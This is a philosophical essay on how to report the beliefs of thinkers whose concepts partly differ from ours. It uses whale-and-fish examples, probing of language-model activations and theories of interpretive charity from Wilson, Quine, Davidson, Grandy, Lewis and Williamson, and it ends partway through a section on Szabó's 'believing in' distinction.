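# Attributing beliefs to systems whose concepts partly diverge from human concepts

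## What a belief report says, and how two believers' concepts can differ

A belief ascription is a statement that someone or something believes a certain thing, such as "Galileo believed that the earth moves" or "Nora thinks that whales are fish". People use such statements mostly to explain and predict what others do. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she is coming to the party, so we expect Jay to stay away. The article also points out that we can easily ascribe beliefs across languages. Galileo might have expressed his belief as "La terra si muove", and we still share it with him. We also ascribe beliefs to people who sort the world very differently from us, but this is harder because the words of a report express the reporter's concepts. A concept is what a thinker uses to think about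 a kind of thing, and the believer may have different concepts or lack some of the reporter's.

Six-year-old Nora's belief about whales is false, but the report that she holds it is true, because the report only has to describe Nora correctly. Philosophers disagree about what in Nora makes the report true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most hold that believing something involves having an inner representation with the right content, which plays the right part in thought and action. Others look to the pattern of what a being does and would do. The dispute makes little practical difference with a six-year-old but more with a machine, because researchers can inspect its internal workings.

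### Her terms, or the object

Nora sees a dark shape lying still in the water and says, "It's asleep." Marine biologists have catalogued the animal as Number 42. Her father can truthfully tell one of them, "Nora thinks Number 42 is asleep," though Nora has never heard of the catalogue. His report identifies the object her belief is about. A report in Nora's own terms would use only words she would accept, such as "Nora thinks the big thing out there is asleep." Philosophers call the father's kind of report *de re* (about the thing) and a report in the believer's terms *de dicto* (about what is said).

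Swapping names tells the two apart. In a *de re* report, any other name for the same object will do as well. In a *de dicto* report, a swap can turn a truth into a falsehood. The standard example comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Ralph sees a man in a trenchcoat and takes him for a spy; the man is Ortcutt, the mayor, and Ralph would deny that the mayor is a spy. So Ralph believes of the mayor that he is a spy, without believing that the mayor is a spy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* sets out a related contrast in logical notation, where ∃x means "there is some x such that":

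- Ralph believes: ∃x (x is a spy)
- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

The upper formula means only that Ralph thinks there are spies, as nearly everyone does, while the lower one means that he suspects a particular person. Quine thought the lower formula made no sense as it stands, and philosophers still argue over whether the difference comes from the sentence itself or from the conversation around it.

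*De re* reports let us talk about the beliefs of people who lack our vocabulary, but they need a real link between believer and object. Suppose Nora reasons that one whale must be the oldest in the sea, and that the oldest must be wrinkled. If biologists later found the oldest whale, it would be odd to tell them that Nora had all along believed *that animal* to be wrinkled. These reports also let us change only how we refer to the object. In "Nora thinks Number 42 is a fish", we may replace "Number 42" with another name for the same animal, but "fish" still describes how Nora classes it. "Whales are fish" is a general belief, not one about a particular animal, so whether we report it correctly depends on how close her concept of a fish is to ours.

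### Concept, conception, stereotype, extension

The extension of a word or concept is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "whale" is the set of all whales. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a speaker's community and surroundings help to fix extensions. He also warned that the notion of an extension idealises a good deal. A thing is either in a set or not, but many plants are neither clearly trees nor clearly something else.

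A conception is the body of opinions a thinker holds about the things a concept applies to. Many conceptions can go with one concept, and a conception can be wrong. In the philosopher Georges Rey's words, "Concepts are what remain stable across variability in conceptions". Lalumera (2013), in *On the explanatory value of the concept-conception distinction*, argues that we need the distinction to make sense of disagreement. Suppose Nora thinks whales are fish, and her teacher tells her they are not. The teacher thinks Nora is wrong, and before long Nora will think so too. If every difference of opinion made a different concept, they would be talking about different things and could end the argument by agreeing to use two words.

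That leaves open what the stable part is, and Lalumera surveys conflicting answers. Ruth Millikan holds that a concept is an ability to recognise the same thing again, and that a conception is all the ways a person has of doing so. Christopher Peacocke holds that public standards determine when a concept applies, and that each person has a more or less accurate internal version of those standards.

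A stereotype, in Putnam's sense, is the set of standard opinions about a kind that a competent user of its name is expected to know. It is narrower than a conception. An English speaker has to know that stereotypical tigers have stripes, and someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word. The stereotype need not be true. The stereotype of gold includes being yellow, though Putnam says pure gold is nearly white, and three centuries ago the New England stereotype of a witch included pacts with Satan. Nora knows that whales are enormous, live in the sea and spout, which is enough for her to have the word "whale". Her opinion that they are fish is part of her conception but not of the stereotype.

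### Four ways in which two believers can differ

The mildest difference is when two believers have different opinions about the same things. Nora and her teacher would point to the same animals as whales but say different things about them. Nora's view is common among pupils. According to *Common Misconceptions about Mammals*, a page for schoolteachers from Beyond Penguins and Polar Bears, they tend to sort animals by habitat, movement and body covering, and so often group whales with fish. Belief reports usually remain correct despite this sort of difference. For example, Shakespeare and a modern physician both believe that blood is red, even if they would agree on little else about blood.

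Two believers can also pick out the same things by different features. Putnam uses the old example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature with one organ has the other, the two phrases have the same extension, yet someone might sort animals by their hearts for years and never think about kidneys. It would be a mistake to report that this person believes frogs have kidneys. Likewise, Nora recognises whales by their spouts and a sonar operator recognises them by their calls, so a recording of whale song would prompt a belief about whales only in the operator. Putnam also imagines a people who count someone as knowing their word for elms, *uhaba'*, only if that person can recognise an elm on sight. English speakers can know the word "elm" without this skill, so he judges the translation only approximately correct, although both words refer to the same trees.

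Overlapping extensions cause more trouble, as they did in an 1818 New York jury trial. *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, from the Historical Society of the New York Courts, recounts that a state law required the inspection of fish oil, with a penalty of $25 a barrel. An inspector, James Maurice, demanded his fee on three casks of whale oil. The merchant, Samuel Judd, refused to pay on the grounds that whales are not fish. Phillips's *Cetacean semantics* quotes the trial record, in which the naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified for Judd "that a whale is no more a fish than a man". The jury found for the inspector after fifteen minutes.

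The jurors may have held a false belief about whales, or a true one about a category that they called "fish". In *On Whales and Fish*, Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña (2020) compare "fish" with "dead" and "fruit". Doctors who once pronounced revivable patients dead were wrong, even if they followed the practice of the day, because by "dead" they meant the real and irreversible condition. But nobody was mistaken in 1893 when the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes counted as vegetables for customs duty, and everyone involved knew that botanists call them fruit. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña think that "fish" in 1818 resembled both words, and that our mixed reaction to the verdict is justified.

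In their account, the jury did not question that whales are mammals, which seems to settle much of the narrower question of how to report what the jurors believed. Nora will probably change her mind if she is told that whales breathe air and suckle their young, and that such animals are not fish. The jurors had heard all that and kept to their verdict. Saying today, without explanation, that "they believed that whales are fish" attributes to them a zoological error they did not make. The older usage also survives. *Ethnotaxonomical considerations and usage of ichthyofauna in a fishing community* describes fishermen in Ceará, in north-eastern Brazil, who class whales, dolphins and manatees as *peixes* by body shape and habitat. The philosopher John Dupré, in the MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, doubts that either "whale" or "fish" is really a scientific term.

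Finally, one believer may have a category that the other lacks. Nora has never met the idea of a mammal, so "Nora thinks whales are fish" does not imply that she thinks they are not mammals. She has no opinion about that. Adults can be in a similar position. *Whales, dolphins or fishes?* reports interviews with 70 fishers in São Sebastião, also in Brazil, whose answers classed whales as fish (37%), as mammals (28%), or simply as "non-fish" (20%). A reporter who heard "not fish" and wrote down "mammal" would have added a claim the fisher had not made. A missing word is a smaller obstacle than a missing category. English has no single word for the Ceará group, for example, but can describe it in a phrase.

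### Looking inside a language model

With people, we find out about such differences by asking. With artificial neural networks, we can also examine the computation inside them. A neural network is a computational system that learns a task from examples. It consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the numbers the units compute, called activations, change with the input.

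A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is, given the ones before:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A good language model gives "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". It writes by repeatedly adding a likely token to the text. Further training on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked turns it into a chatbot. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against concluding that such a system only predicts tokens, because the goal that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what it does.

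Researchers look at a model's activations to see what it does internally. Millière and Buckner explain the method with an example from grammar. A model given "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether anything inside the model reflects that the subject is plural, researchers record the activations for many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural. They train a probe, a small classifier, to tell the two groups apart using only the activations, then test it on new sentences. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about grammatical number.

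The model may still not use that information. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her wrist, but the child does not use her wrist bones to answer when someone asks how old she is. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change its activations and observe the effect on its output. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is good evidence that the model had relied on it.

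A belief must also be capable of being wrong, and the two methods together can provide evidence of an error. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe decodes "plural" from the activations at that moment, and shifting them towards "singular" corrects the verb, then the model probably represented the subject as plural and chose the verb accordingly. Millière and Buckner add that calling this an error presupposes a theory of what the activations are supposed to track.

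Probes have a further weakness where concepts diverge, because the researcher supplies the labels. If a network sorts animals as Nora does, by whether they live in water, a probe trained to find "fish" in it could score perfectly on salmon, trout, cows and horses. An intervention might work as well, since moving the activations across the probe's boundary would change the network's later output about the animal. The researcher would discover that the network's category differs from ours only by testing an animal that the two categories sort differently, such as a whale.

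### Where reports give out

A belief report's truth and its usefulness do not always go together. "Nora thinks Number 42 is asleep" is true, but it would not help someone predict her answer to "Is Number 42 asleep?", because the question would puzzle her. "Nora thinks whales are not mammals" is false, but someone who relied on it would correctly predict that she will leave whales out when she lists the animals that give milk.

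There is also no obvious point at which differences between concepts make a belief report wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary woman, Ani, who starts out much like Nora, believing that salmon are fish and that whales are too. Her other opinions then grow stranger by small steps, until by "fish" she means an earthly animal in regular contact with Martians, a group she thinks includes salmon, whales, leopards and banana slugs. By then "Ani believes that salmon are fish" is clearly no longer right, but no single step made it wrong. Holists respond that sameness of belief was a matter of degree from the start. They must then explain which differences matter a lot and which hardly matter at all, and according to the encyclopedia, there is no known influential attempt to do so.

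There may even be cases in which nothing about the believer settles beforehand what their concept covers. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña retell a thought experiment by the philosopher Henry Jackman about islanders who call birds *aves* and have never seen anything else fly. If the first aeroplane they see is in the air, they call it an *ave* and conclude that not all *aves* are alive. If they first see it on the ground, they decide that it is not an *ave* and that some other things can fly. Either way, they would say they were using the word as before. A visitor who translated *ave* as "bird" before the aeroplane came would have had no evidence against the translation.

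If a believer's concepts only partly match ours, at what point does a report that puts its beliefs in our words stop being true, and at what point does it stop being useful? Can anyone locate either point before a report has gone wrong?

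## The ketch, the yawl and the man with the martini: charity in interpretation

Nora's father can find out what she means by "fish" by asking her, because he understands the rest of her English. An interpreter among speakers of an unknown language has to work out what they believe and what their words mean at the same time. Philosophers use the term radical interpretation for working out what a being believes, wants and means without assuming any of it in advance. Many of them think it requires a principle of charity, a rule that the interpretation should make the being largely right or rational. When someone makes an odd remark, the interpreter uses the rule to decide whether the speaker has an odd belief or is only using words in an unusual way. Philosophers have disagreed about what the rule should be, and much of their argument has been about small examples.

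### Counting true sentences

The philosopher N. L. Wilson named the principle in 1959, while trying to explain how names attach to people. He imagined a man, Charles, who says just five things about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, died by murder on the Ides of March, overused a Latin construction called the ablative absolute, and had Boadicea for a wife. Wilson proposed that the name stands for whoever makes the largest number of these statements true. If T(x) is the number that are true when "Caesar" stands for x, then:

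- T(Julius Caesar) = 4
- T(Prasutagus) = 1

Prasutagus, a king in Roman Britain, was Boadicea's actual husband. So Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

Under Wilson's rule, a name can refer to someone even if most of the speaker's beliefs about him are false. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, considers someone with fifteen beliefs about "Aristotle", seven of them true of one man and no more than six true of anyone else. The name refers to that man, although eight of the beliefs are false of him. Jackman thinks later philosophers often confused finding the referent that makes the most beliefs true with finding one that makes a majority of them true.

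Counting works for five statements but not for everything a person believes. Anyone who thinks that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on. Jackman therefore weighs beliefs instead. One belief outweighs another if the person would keep it and drop the other on learning that one of them is false. Suppose a man feels drops on his head and says that it is raining, when the water is dripping from air conditioners. His remark would be true if he used "rain" to include such drips, but he also believes that rain does not come out of air conditioners, and he would sooner give up the remark than that belief. So he means what we mean by "rain" and has made an ordinary mistake.

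The same test distinguishes Nora, who would probably give up calling whales fish, from the New York jurors, who did not. Breathing air and giving milk seem never to have mattered much to what the jurors meant by "fish". The test will not settle every case, because Jackman accepts that someone might keep belief A over B, B over C and C over A. The order may also vary with the situation, as it seems to for his islanders and the aeroplane. In such cases, what the person means may be indefinite too.

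Wilson's rule doesn't require the believer to be built like us. A Martian could have made Charles's five remarks, and the count of true remarks would be the same. But the interpreter must already know which sentences the speaker accepts, and she can only try referents she can think of.

### Silly beliefs and bad translations

Quine took up Wilson's principle in 1960 as advice for translators. In his words, "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". He applied the principle most confidently to logic. If speakers accept a compound sentence but reject one of its parts, "and" is the wrong translation for the word that joins the parts. We do the same in our own language. When a friend answers a question with "yes and no", we assume she takes the question in two senses, since hardly anyone would affirm and deny the same thing.

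Outside logic, Quine's maxim discourages ascribing exotic beliefs but doesn't forbid it. He let his imaginary linguist translate a firmly held local belief as "All rabbits are men reincarnate", but only if every way of avoiding that translation would make the dictionary much more complicated. So a reporter may ascribe a strange belief to people whose concepts diverge from hers if enough ordinary translations support the strange one.

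Quine later put the advice as "Save the obvious". A translator should turn sentences that nearly all the speakers accept without hesitation, such as one they accept whenever it rains, into English sentences that are true and preferably obvious. Jackman points out that the advice covers only part of what people believe and gives little guidance on the rest. It also depends on the same things being obvious to the translator and the speakers. This is a reasonable assumption about two people standing in the rain, but a creature that found its way by smell would find other things obvious.

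Some critics think that a good translation can preserve a contradiction. *A New Approach to Charity*, by the philosopher Trudy Govier, describes an example from Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is, at the same moment, here and not here. He used the German for "and" and "not" in familiar ways, so Thagard and Nisbett conclude that a translator who removed the contradiction would fail to take him seriously. They think an interpreter can call people irrational without overwhelming evidence, as long as she has an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they break the rules of reasoning. Govier shares their caution about charity, partly because an interpreter who always finds agreement may no longer be learning anything about other people. But we can recognise Hegel's contradiction only because so much of his German is easy to translate, and Govier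 notes that Quine could probably accept the example for that reason.

### A handsome yawl

Donald Davidson, who did more than anyone to develop the principle, gave an everyday example in 1974. You and a friend see a ketch sail by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have two masts, with the shorter one behind, but that mast stands forward of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is and so have a false belief about the boat. Or he may have seen it correctly and call boats of that kind "yawls". If his eyesight is good and his view is clear, Davidson thinks the second explanation is more plausible. You give up the assumption that he uses the word as you do, because otherwise you would have to attribute to him a mistake that you cannot explain.

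You could ask your friend where the shorter mast stands. If he says "behind the rudder post", he has probably misjudged the boat. If he says "in front of it", he probably uses "yawl" differently. But his answer helps only if you know what he means by "behind" and "rudder post". You know what a friend means by them, but a radical interpreter would have to interpret those words too.

Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, explains how Davidson tried to get around this circularity. Whether a person accepts a sentence depends on what the person believes and what the sentence means. If we knew either, we could work out the other, but a radical interpreter starts with neither. Davidson assumed that she can tell which sentences people accept. If she also assumes that their beliefs about their surroundings are mostly true, she can match sentences to the circumstances in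 which people accept them. A sentence that people accept when a rabbit runs past, and reject otherwise, is probably about rabbits.

The interpreter's aim is a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* uses a German example:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

Such a theory can be true and still get meanings wrong. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is equally true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson replied that the theory has to work for the whole language. An interpreter who took *Schnee* to mean grass would soon meet Germans pointing at snow and saying "Das ist Schnee!" Davidson added that each statement in the theory has to hold as a law and not by coincidence, so the grass version fails because "Schnee ist weiss" would be false if snow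 were black, whatever the colour of grass.

The same difficulty arises with "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". Swapping one for the other in a translation makes no difference to how many of a speaker's remarks about frogs or dogs are true, so an interpreter who only counts true remarks cannot choose between the translations. The interpreter has to look at what prompts the remarks and notice that the speaker listens to chests.

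### Why error needs company

Davidson thought we have no choice about charity. If we want to understand others, he wrote, "we must count them right in most matters". His argument starts from the claim that having even one belief requires having many others. In Ludwig's example, we would not say that someone believes there is a gun in the desk drawer unless she also believes that guns fire bullets, that desks are solid and that drawers have space inside. These other beliefs help make it a belief about a gun. Without enough of them, nothing would make it about guns instead of something else, so she would have nothing to be wrong about. Davidson even asked whether ancient people who thought that the earth was flat, and knew nothing of the solar system, were really thinking about the earth. In the same way, your friend can mistake a ketch for a yawl only if he is right about much else, such as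 boats, masts and water.

He also used the argument to deny that any conceptual scheme could be untranslatable, and he held on related grounds that animals without language have no beliefs.

Ludwig separates two demands that Davidson at first treated as one. The first, coherence, requires a person's beliefs to fit with one another and with her desires well enough to make sense of what she does. The second, which Davidson called correspondence, requires her beliefs about her surroundings to be mostly true. A person could meet the first demand and fail the second, like the man Descartes imagined who reasons perfectly while a demon feeds him false experiences.

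The case for coherence rests on what it is to be an agent. If a person's beliefs and actions fit together less and less, we first call her confused, then very confused, and eventually we no longer know what it would mean to say she believes something. There is no sharp line, but Ludwig thinks anything we treat as an agent has to be largely reasonable.

Psychologists have found that people do badly at some simple reasoning tasks, which may seem to refute this. In one experiment, participants see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must turn over as few cards as they can to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. They should turn over the E and the 4, but many choose the E and the 5. Ludwig replies that experimenters can recognise the mistake only because the participants otherwise behave sensibly: they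 understand the instructions, want to do the task and turn over cards in order to do it. Some participants may also have understood the rule differently. A card sharp who says "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace" usually implies that all the aces have the mark. Anyone who understood the experimenter's rule similarly had good reason to turn over the 5. As with the yawl, an observer has to decide whether someone has made a mistake or understands the words in an unexpected way.

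Coherence allows very strange opinions, but it limits which concepts we can ascribe. Stephen Stich, following Christopher Cherniak, imagined people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. Ludwig doubts that such people are possible. Someone who accepted "That is a red boat" but could not infer that the thing was a boat would not have our concepts of red and boat. So an interpreter who uses one of her own concepts to report a belief is committed to saying that the believer can draw the simplest inferences involving that concept. This demands more than sorting objects correctly, though philosophers still have to say which inferences are simple enough to count.

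A system can be a coherent believer without being built like us. Daniel Dennett applies the same assumption to a chess computer. We can often predict its reply by asking what a good move would be, given its information about the position. Stich objected that if we assume too much rationality, we can no longer describe mistakes as mistakes. If a weak chess program regularly left its queen undefended, we could explain the blunder only by a fault in its machinery, not by its beliefs. Dennett says beliefs are "in general" true, which leaves room for occasional mistakes, but Govier finds him unclear on how many.

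The demand for truth is harder to defend. Davidson argued that language exists for communication, so any speaker must be open to interpretation from public evidence, and that such interpretation would be impossible if speakers' beliefs about their surroundings were mostly false. Ludwig accepts that language is public but thinks this supports only the conclusion that speakers could be understood by people who have similar beliefs and whose languages can express much the same things. Davidson needs the stronger claim that any speaker could interpret any other in any circumstances. The philosopher Arvid Båve examines several versions of charity and argues that the reasons philosophers have given do not establish any version strong enough to rule out massive error.

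Ludwig says we can still interpret one another even if the demand for truth fails. The people we meet belong to our species, have bodies like ours and live in similar places, so we can make good guesses about what they are thinking. This is probably how we understand a friend who points at a boat. But this approach doesn't guarantee that strangers' beliefs are mostly true, and it helps little with a being of another kind.

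### Wrong about almost everything

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued against the demand for truth in two ways. In a 1977 paper he drew on the idea that what we are thinking about depends partly on our surroundings and history. Saul Kripke had argued that we could refer to the logician Gödel by name even if everything we believed about Gödel were false of him and true of somebody else, because our use of the name goes back to Gödel. If so, we can think about an object without being right about it. On this view, the ancients' beliefs could be about the earth, even if false, simply because they were standing on it. The report Nora's father gives about Number 42 relies on the same kind of link to its subject.

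Jackman replies that the connection is itself something people believe in. We take it for granted that a memory comes from the event it is a memory of, and that names pass from speaker to speaker. Most of us would give up a few beliefs about Gödel before giving up these assumptions, so a principle that weighs beliefs gets the right result. The reply seems to work for us, but it makes the right interpretation depend on whether the believer shares our assumptions. Jackman agrees that a radical interpreter cannot simply take this for granted. An interpreter who found no sign of these assumptions would have reason not to ascribe beliefs in Kripke's way.

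A link to the object shows which animal Nora has in mind, but not how she classes it. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn argues that charity is no more necessary for ascribing shared concepts than for saying which object a belief is about. He adds that if Davidson were right, the traditional doubts about whether an external world exists, or whether other people have minds, could not arise. Since they plainly do, McGinn concludes that Davidson must be wrong.

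This will not persuade everyone. Davidson welcomed the result that we cannot be wrong about nearly everything, and he could say that people who entertain the sceptic's doubts overlook what having beliefs requires. Still, the example of the deceived reasoner is hard to dismiss, because we seem to understand what he believes and to know that it is false.

McGinn would have the interpreter ascribe perceptual experiences first, and then beliefs and meanings. If we know that a stick in water looks bent to someone, we can understand why he says it is bent without looking for a reading that makes him right. This allows for widespread error as long as it fits what the believer experiences, but we have to know what he experiences. We can guess what your friend sees when he looks at the ketch, because we know how it would look to us from there. It would be much harder to guess what a creature experiences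 if we did not share its senses.

### A true belief that nobody would ascribe

In 1973 Richard Grandy gave an example in which we would misinterpret a speaker by choosing the reading that makes his remark true. Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man at the party who is drinking a martini is out in the garden, and he is a philosopher. Paul's remark would be true if it were about the man in the garden, but Paul doesn't know that anyone is there. It is far more natural to say that Paul has two false beliefs about the man in front of him, that the man is drinking a martini and that the man is a philosopher.

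Grandy concluded that we should aim for an interpretation we can understand instead of the one that makes the most beliefs true. His principle of humanity is that the connections we ascribe among a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings should be as similar to our own as possible. In Paul's place, we would have made the same mistake about the drink, so we can ascribe it to him. We could not have known about the man in the garden, so we should not ascribe to Paul a belief about that man. The principle therefore rules out ascribing some true beliefs as well as some false ones.

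Jackman thinks the martini case is no objection to Wilson's rule. Paul uses "the man with a martini" to pick out the man in front of him, but the words may still apply to the man in the garden, just as "whale" still means whale when someone points at a seal and says it. Wilson was explaining what words stand for, which can differ from what a speaker has in mind. The distinction is fair, but Grandy's principle is a better guide to whom Paul has in mind, which someone needs to know to report what he believes or predict whom he will walk up to.

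It also handles many conceptual differences well. An interpreter can accept that people believe the lights over a marsh are spirits, without finding a sense in which they are right, because she can see how someone with their upbringing might come to think so. But of all these principles, this one depends most openly on the believer being like us. Asking "What would I think in his place?" helps us interpret Paul, but it is a poor way to interpret a being that learns differently. Such a being's mistakes might make sense only in light of how it learns, and it might know things that we could not have known in its place.

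According to Jackman, Grandy described the principle as a practical constraint that we could do without if we knew every physical fact about a person and how the person was designed. The next year, David Lewis asked what an interpreter who knew all the physical facts would do.

### Karl from the outside in

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves and what has reached his eyes and ears. We then have to work out what he believes and wants and what the sentences of his language mean. Siantonas (2023) explains that we assume all the physical facts so that we only have to find the principles that link them to meaning. The exercise belongs to interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour as rational. On this view, the principles that guide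 an interpreter also determine what Karl believes.

Lewis proposed six constraints:

- Charity: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given the life he has led.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: his sentences have meanings that fit a convention, among speakers of his language, of saying what is true and expecting it from others.
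- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules produces those meanings.
- Manifestation: the beliefs he would express in his own language normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Davidson's interpreter starts with the sentences that people accept. Lewis preferred to start with Karl's behaviour and history, use charity and rationalization to work out his beliefs and desires, and only then interpret his language. Karl's actions can then correct a misleading first impression of his words. If he says "It's dry out" while opening an umbrella, we should consider whether he uses "dry" differently.

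Lewis's standard of what Karl "ought to believe" is less severe than it sounds. Jackman quotes Lewis's explanation that it means what we believe, "or perhaps what we would have believed in his place", which brings Lewis close to Grandy. Lewis suggested that a single way of learning from evidence should lead from our histories to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's history to roughly his. On this view, Karl can disagree with us about almost anything if he has had very different evidence, but he cannot have learned from it in a way quite unlike ours. Lewis began with only physical facts, but he assumed that the physical system was a person, and we would have to check whether that assumption holds for a machine.

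The triangle constraint raises another problem when concepts diverge, because it presupposes that our language can state what Karl believes. If he has a category that no phrase of ours expresses, we must either extend our language or accept a report that only roughly matches. Jackman also complains that Lewis requires Karl to satisfy charity only "more or less". That may be enough for a rule of thumb, but it is hard to see how a rule that is only more or less satisfied could fix what words mean.

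Even with all six constraints in place, too many interpretations may fit. Suppose Karl uses a word for all the whales he meets. It might mean "whale", or it might mean "whale that someone has seen by the year 2100, or trout that no one has seen by then". Everything he has said so far fits both. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* recounts how the difference between natural and unnatural properties became central to Lewis's thinking about language in the 1980s. Being a whale is a more natural property than being a whale or a trout depending on when someone sees it. Weatherson writes in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that many readers take Lewis to hold that a word means the most natural property that more or less fits its use, though Wolfgang Schwarz thinks they have misread him. Such a rule would exclude bizarre translations without assuming that Karl is like us,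 but it could make us too quick to ascribe our own categories. With the fishermen of Ceará, for example, an interpreter who insisted on a tidier group than *peixes* would get their beliefs wrong. Researchers have since tried to give Lewis's problem a computational form.

### Knowing instead of being right

Paul's remark about the martini could have been true by luck, and luck also bothers Timothy Williamson. He proposes that the correct interpretation of someone is the one on which she knows the most. In one of his examples, a man thinks he can read people's characters and histories from their faces. He sees a woman and forms many opinions about her, which are all false of her but happen to be true of another woman he has never met. If we maximised truth, we might have to say that his opinions are about the other woman. But he could know none of these things about her, so reading him that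 way adds nothing to his knowledge. He can know a few things about the woman he sees, such as that she is standing there.

Siantonas explains why a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. Suppose you mistake a screen showing random weather for a window. The screen shows rain, and it happens to be raining outside. Your belief that it is raining is true, but you could easily have been wrong, so you do not know it. Similarly, Paul's statement does not express knowledge if we take him to be talking about the man in the garden, but he can know that there is a man with a glass in front of him. Williamson's principle also explains why eyesight mattered in Davidson's example. A friend with a clear view can know where the mast stands, so we should look for a meaning of "yawl" that makes his statement something he knows.

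Maximising knowledge helps less when the believer knows equally little on either reading. If your friend sees the boat through fog, he may not know where the mast stands, whatever he means by "yawl". Siantonas discusses examples from M. G. F. Martin and Aidan McGlynn in which maximising knowledge seems to give no clear answer where we would expect one. Williamson has adjusted the theory to deal with Martin's, but Siantonas thinks it still needs more development.

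Siantonas prefers to interpret people as having the best dispositions for acquiring knowledge, even when those dispositions fail to produce it. This proposal implies that a brain in a vat, receiving signals that imitate an ordinary human life, has many beliefs about an external world and that many of them are false. That fits the natural view of the case, which would be hard to accept under Davidson's demand for truth.

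Knowledge depends on how a believer is connected to its surroundings, so neither proposal requires the believer to have human senses. A creature that hears ultrasound can know things about bats that we cannot learn by ear. An interpreter would still have to find out what the creature's senses allow it to know, and some of that knowledge may depend on distinctions she has no words for.

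## Sea serpents and phlogiston: believing in things under a mistaken stereotype

Some people knowingly use a word while rejecting part of what it suggests, unlike a friend who calls a ketch a yawl without doubting the word. *Believing in things* (Szabó 2003) opens with a passage about such people. According to the passage, over five decades more and more men of solid reputation had become at least open-minded about the sea serpent, including some who spoke for scientific and commercial institutions. They used the name reluctantly, because it was the established one. None of them believed in a giant marine snake, but they thought the sea held a large unknown animal, probably a mammal.

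In *There are sea-serpents, Jim, but not as we know them*, Smith (2008) says that these men believe that there are sea serpents, "but not as such". They accept that the things exist but reject part of the stereotype, the standard opinions that go with the name. Smith thinks that a plain yes or no about whether they believe in sea serpents would often mislead. Suppose one of the men, a museum curator, pays for an expedition to find the animal. If we say that he believes there are sea serpents, people will expect him to take an expert on snakes, but if we say that he doesn't, they won't understand why he is paying for the expedition.

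### Szabó's two commitments

Szabó would instead say that the curator believes that there are sea serpents but does not believe in them. Smith sets out the analysis behind this. Someone who believes that there are whales accepts a proposition, which is true or false. On Szabó's account, someone who consciously believes in whales has in mind only what the plural term "whales" expresses. This is part of many propositions, such as the proposition that whales are fish, but it is not true or false by itself. It can still be correct or incorrect as a representation, and Szabó holds that it is correct only if whales exist and the conception of whales is true.

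By "the conception of whales" he means roughly what Putnam meant by a stereotype, not everything that a particular person happens to think about whales. If F stands for any kind of thing, the two states carry different commitments:

- Believing that there are Fs: Fs exist.
- Believing in Fs: Fs exist, and the stereotype of Fs is true.

The curator believes that there are sea serpents, but he does not believe in them, because he thinks the stereotype of them as snakes is wrong. These attitudes are consistent, since sea serpents could exist without fitting the stereotype.

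Szabó hoped to use the distinction in disputes about what exists, especially the dispute over numbers. Nominalists deny that there are any abstract things, which are things with no place in space or time. *Nominalism* (Szabó 2001) explains why this denial is hard to accept. "2 + 2 = 4" is obviously true, and "2" seems to work in it as a name. If a sentence that uses a name this way is true, the name must stand for something, so there is a number 2. Nominalists gain little by avoiding pure arithmetic, because everyday sentences also seem to be about numbers. If the forks and plates on a table pair off exactly, for example, then the number of forks is the number of plates.

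Nominalists ask in return how we could know or even talk about things that never affect anything. The nominalist Hartry Field accepts that "2 + 2 = 4" is false. To show that science could do without numbers, he rewrote Newton's theory of gravitation using points and regions of space-time instead.

Szabó's distinction offers a way to avoid choosing. If the nominalists are right that nothing fits our ordinary conception of numbers, we would have to stop believing in numbers, but we could still believe that there are numbers, because arithmetic is true and implies that there are. In 2001 Szabó listed this idea among several attempts at a middle position and allowed that all of them might fail.

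### Smith's reply

Szabó uses an example from Hamlet to show that a person can have one of the two kinds of belief without the other. Hamlet tells Horatio that there are more things in heaven and earth than Horatio's philosophy includes. Suppose Horatio modestly agrees. Szabó thinks we can then say that Horatio believes that there are things he doesn't believe in, but not that he believes in things he doesn't believe in.

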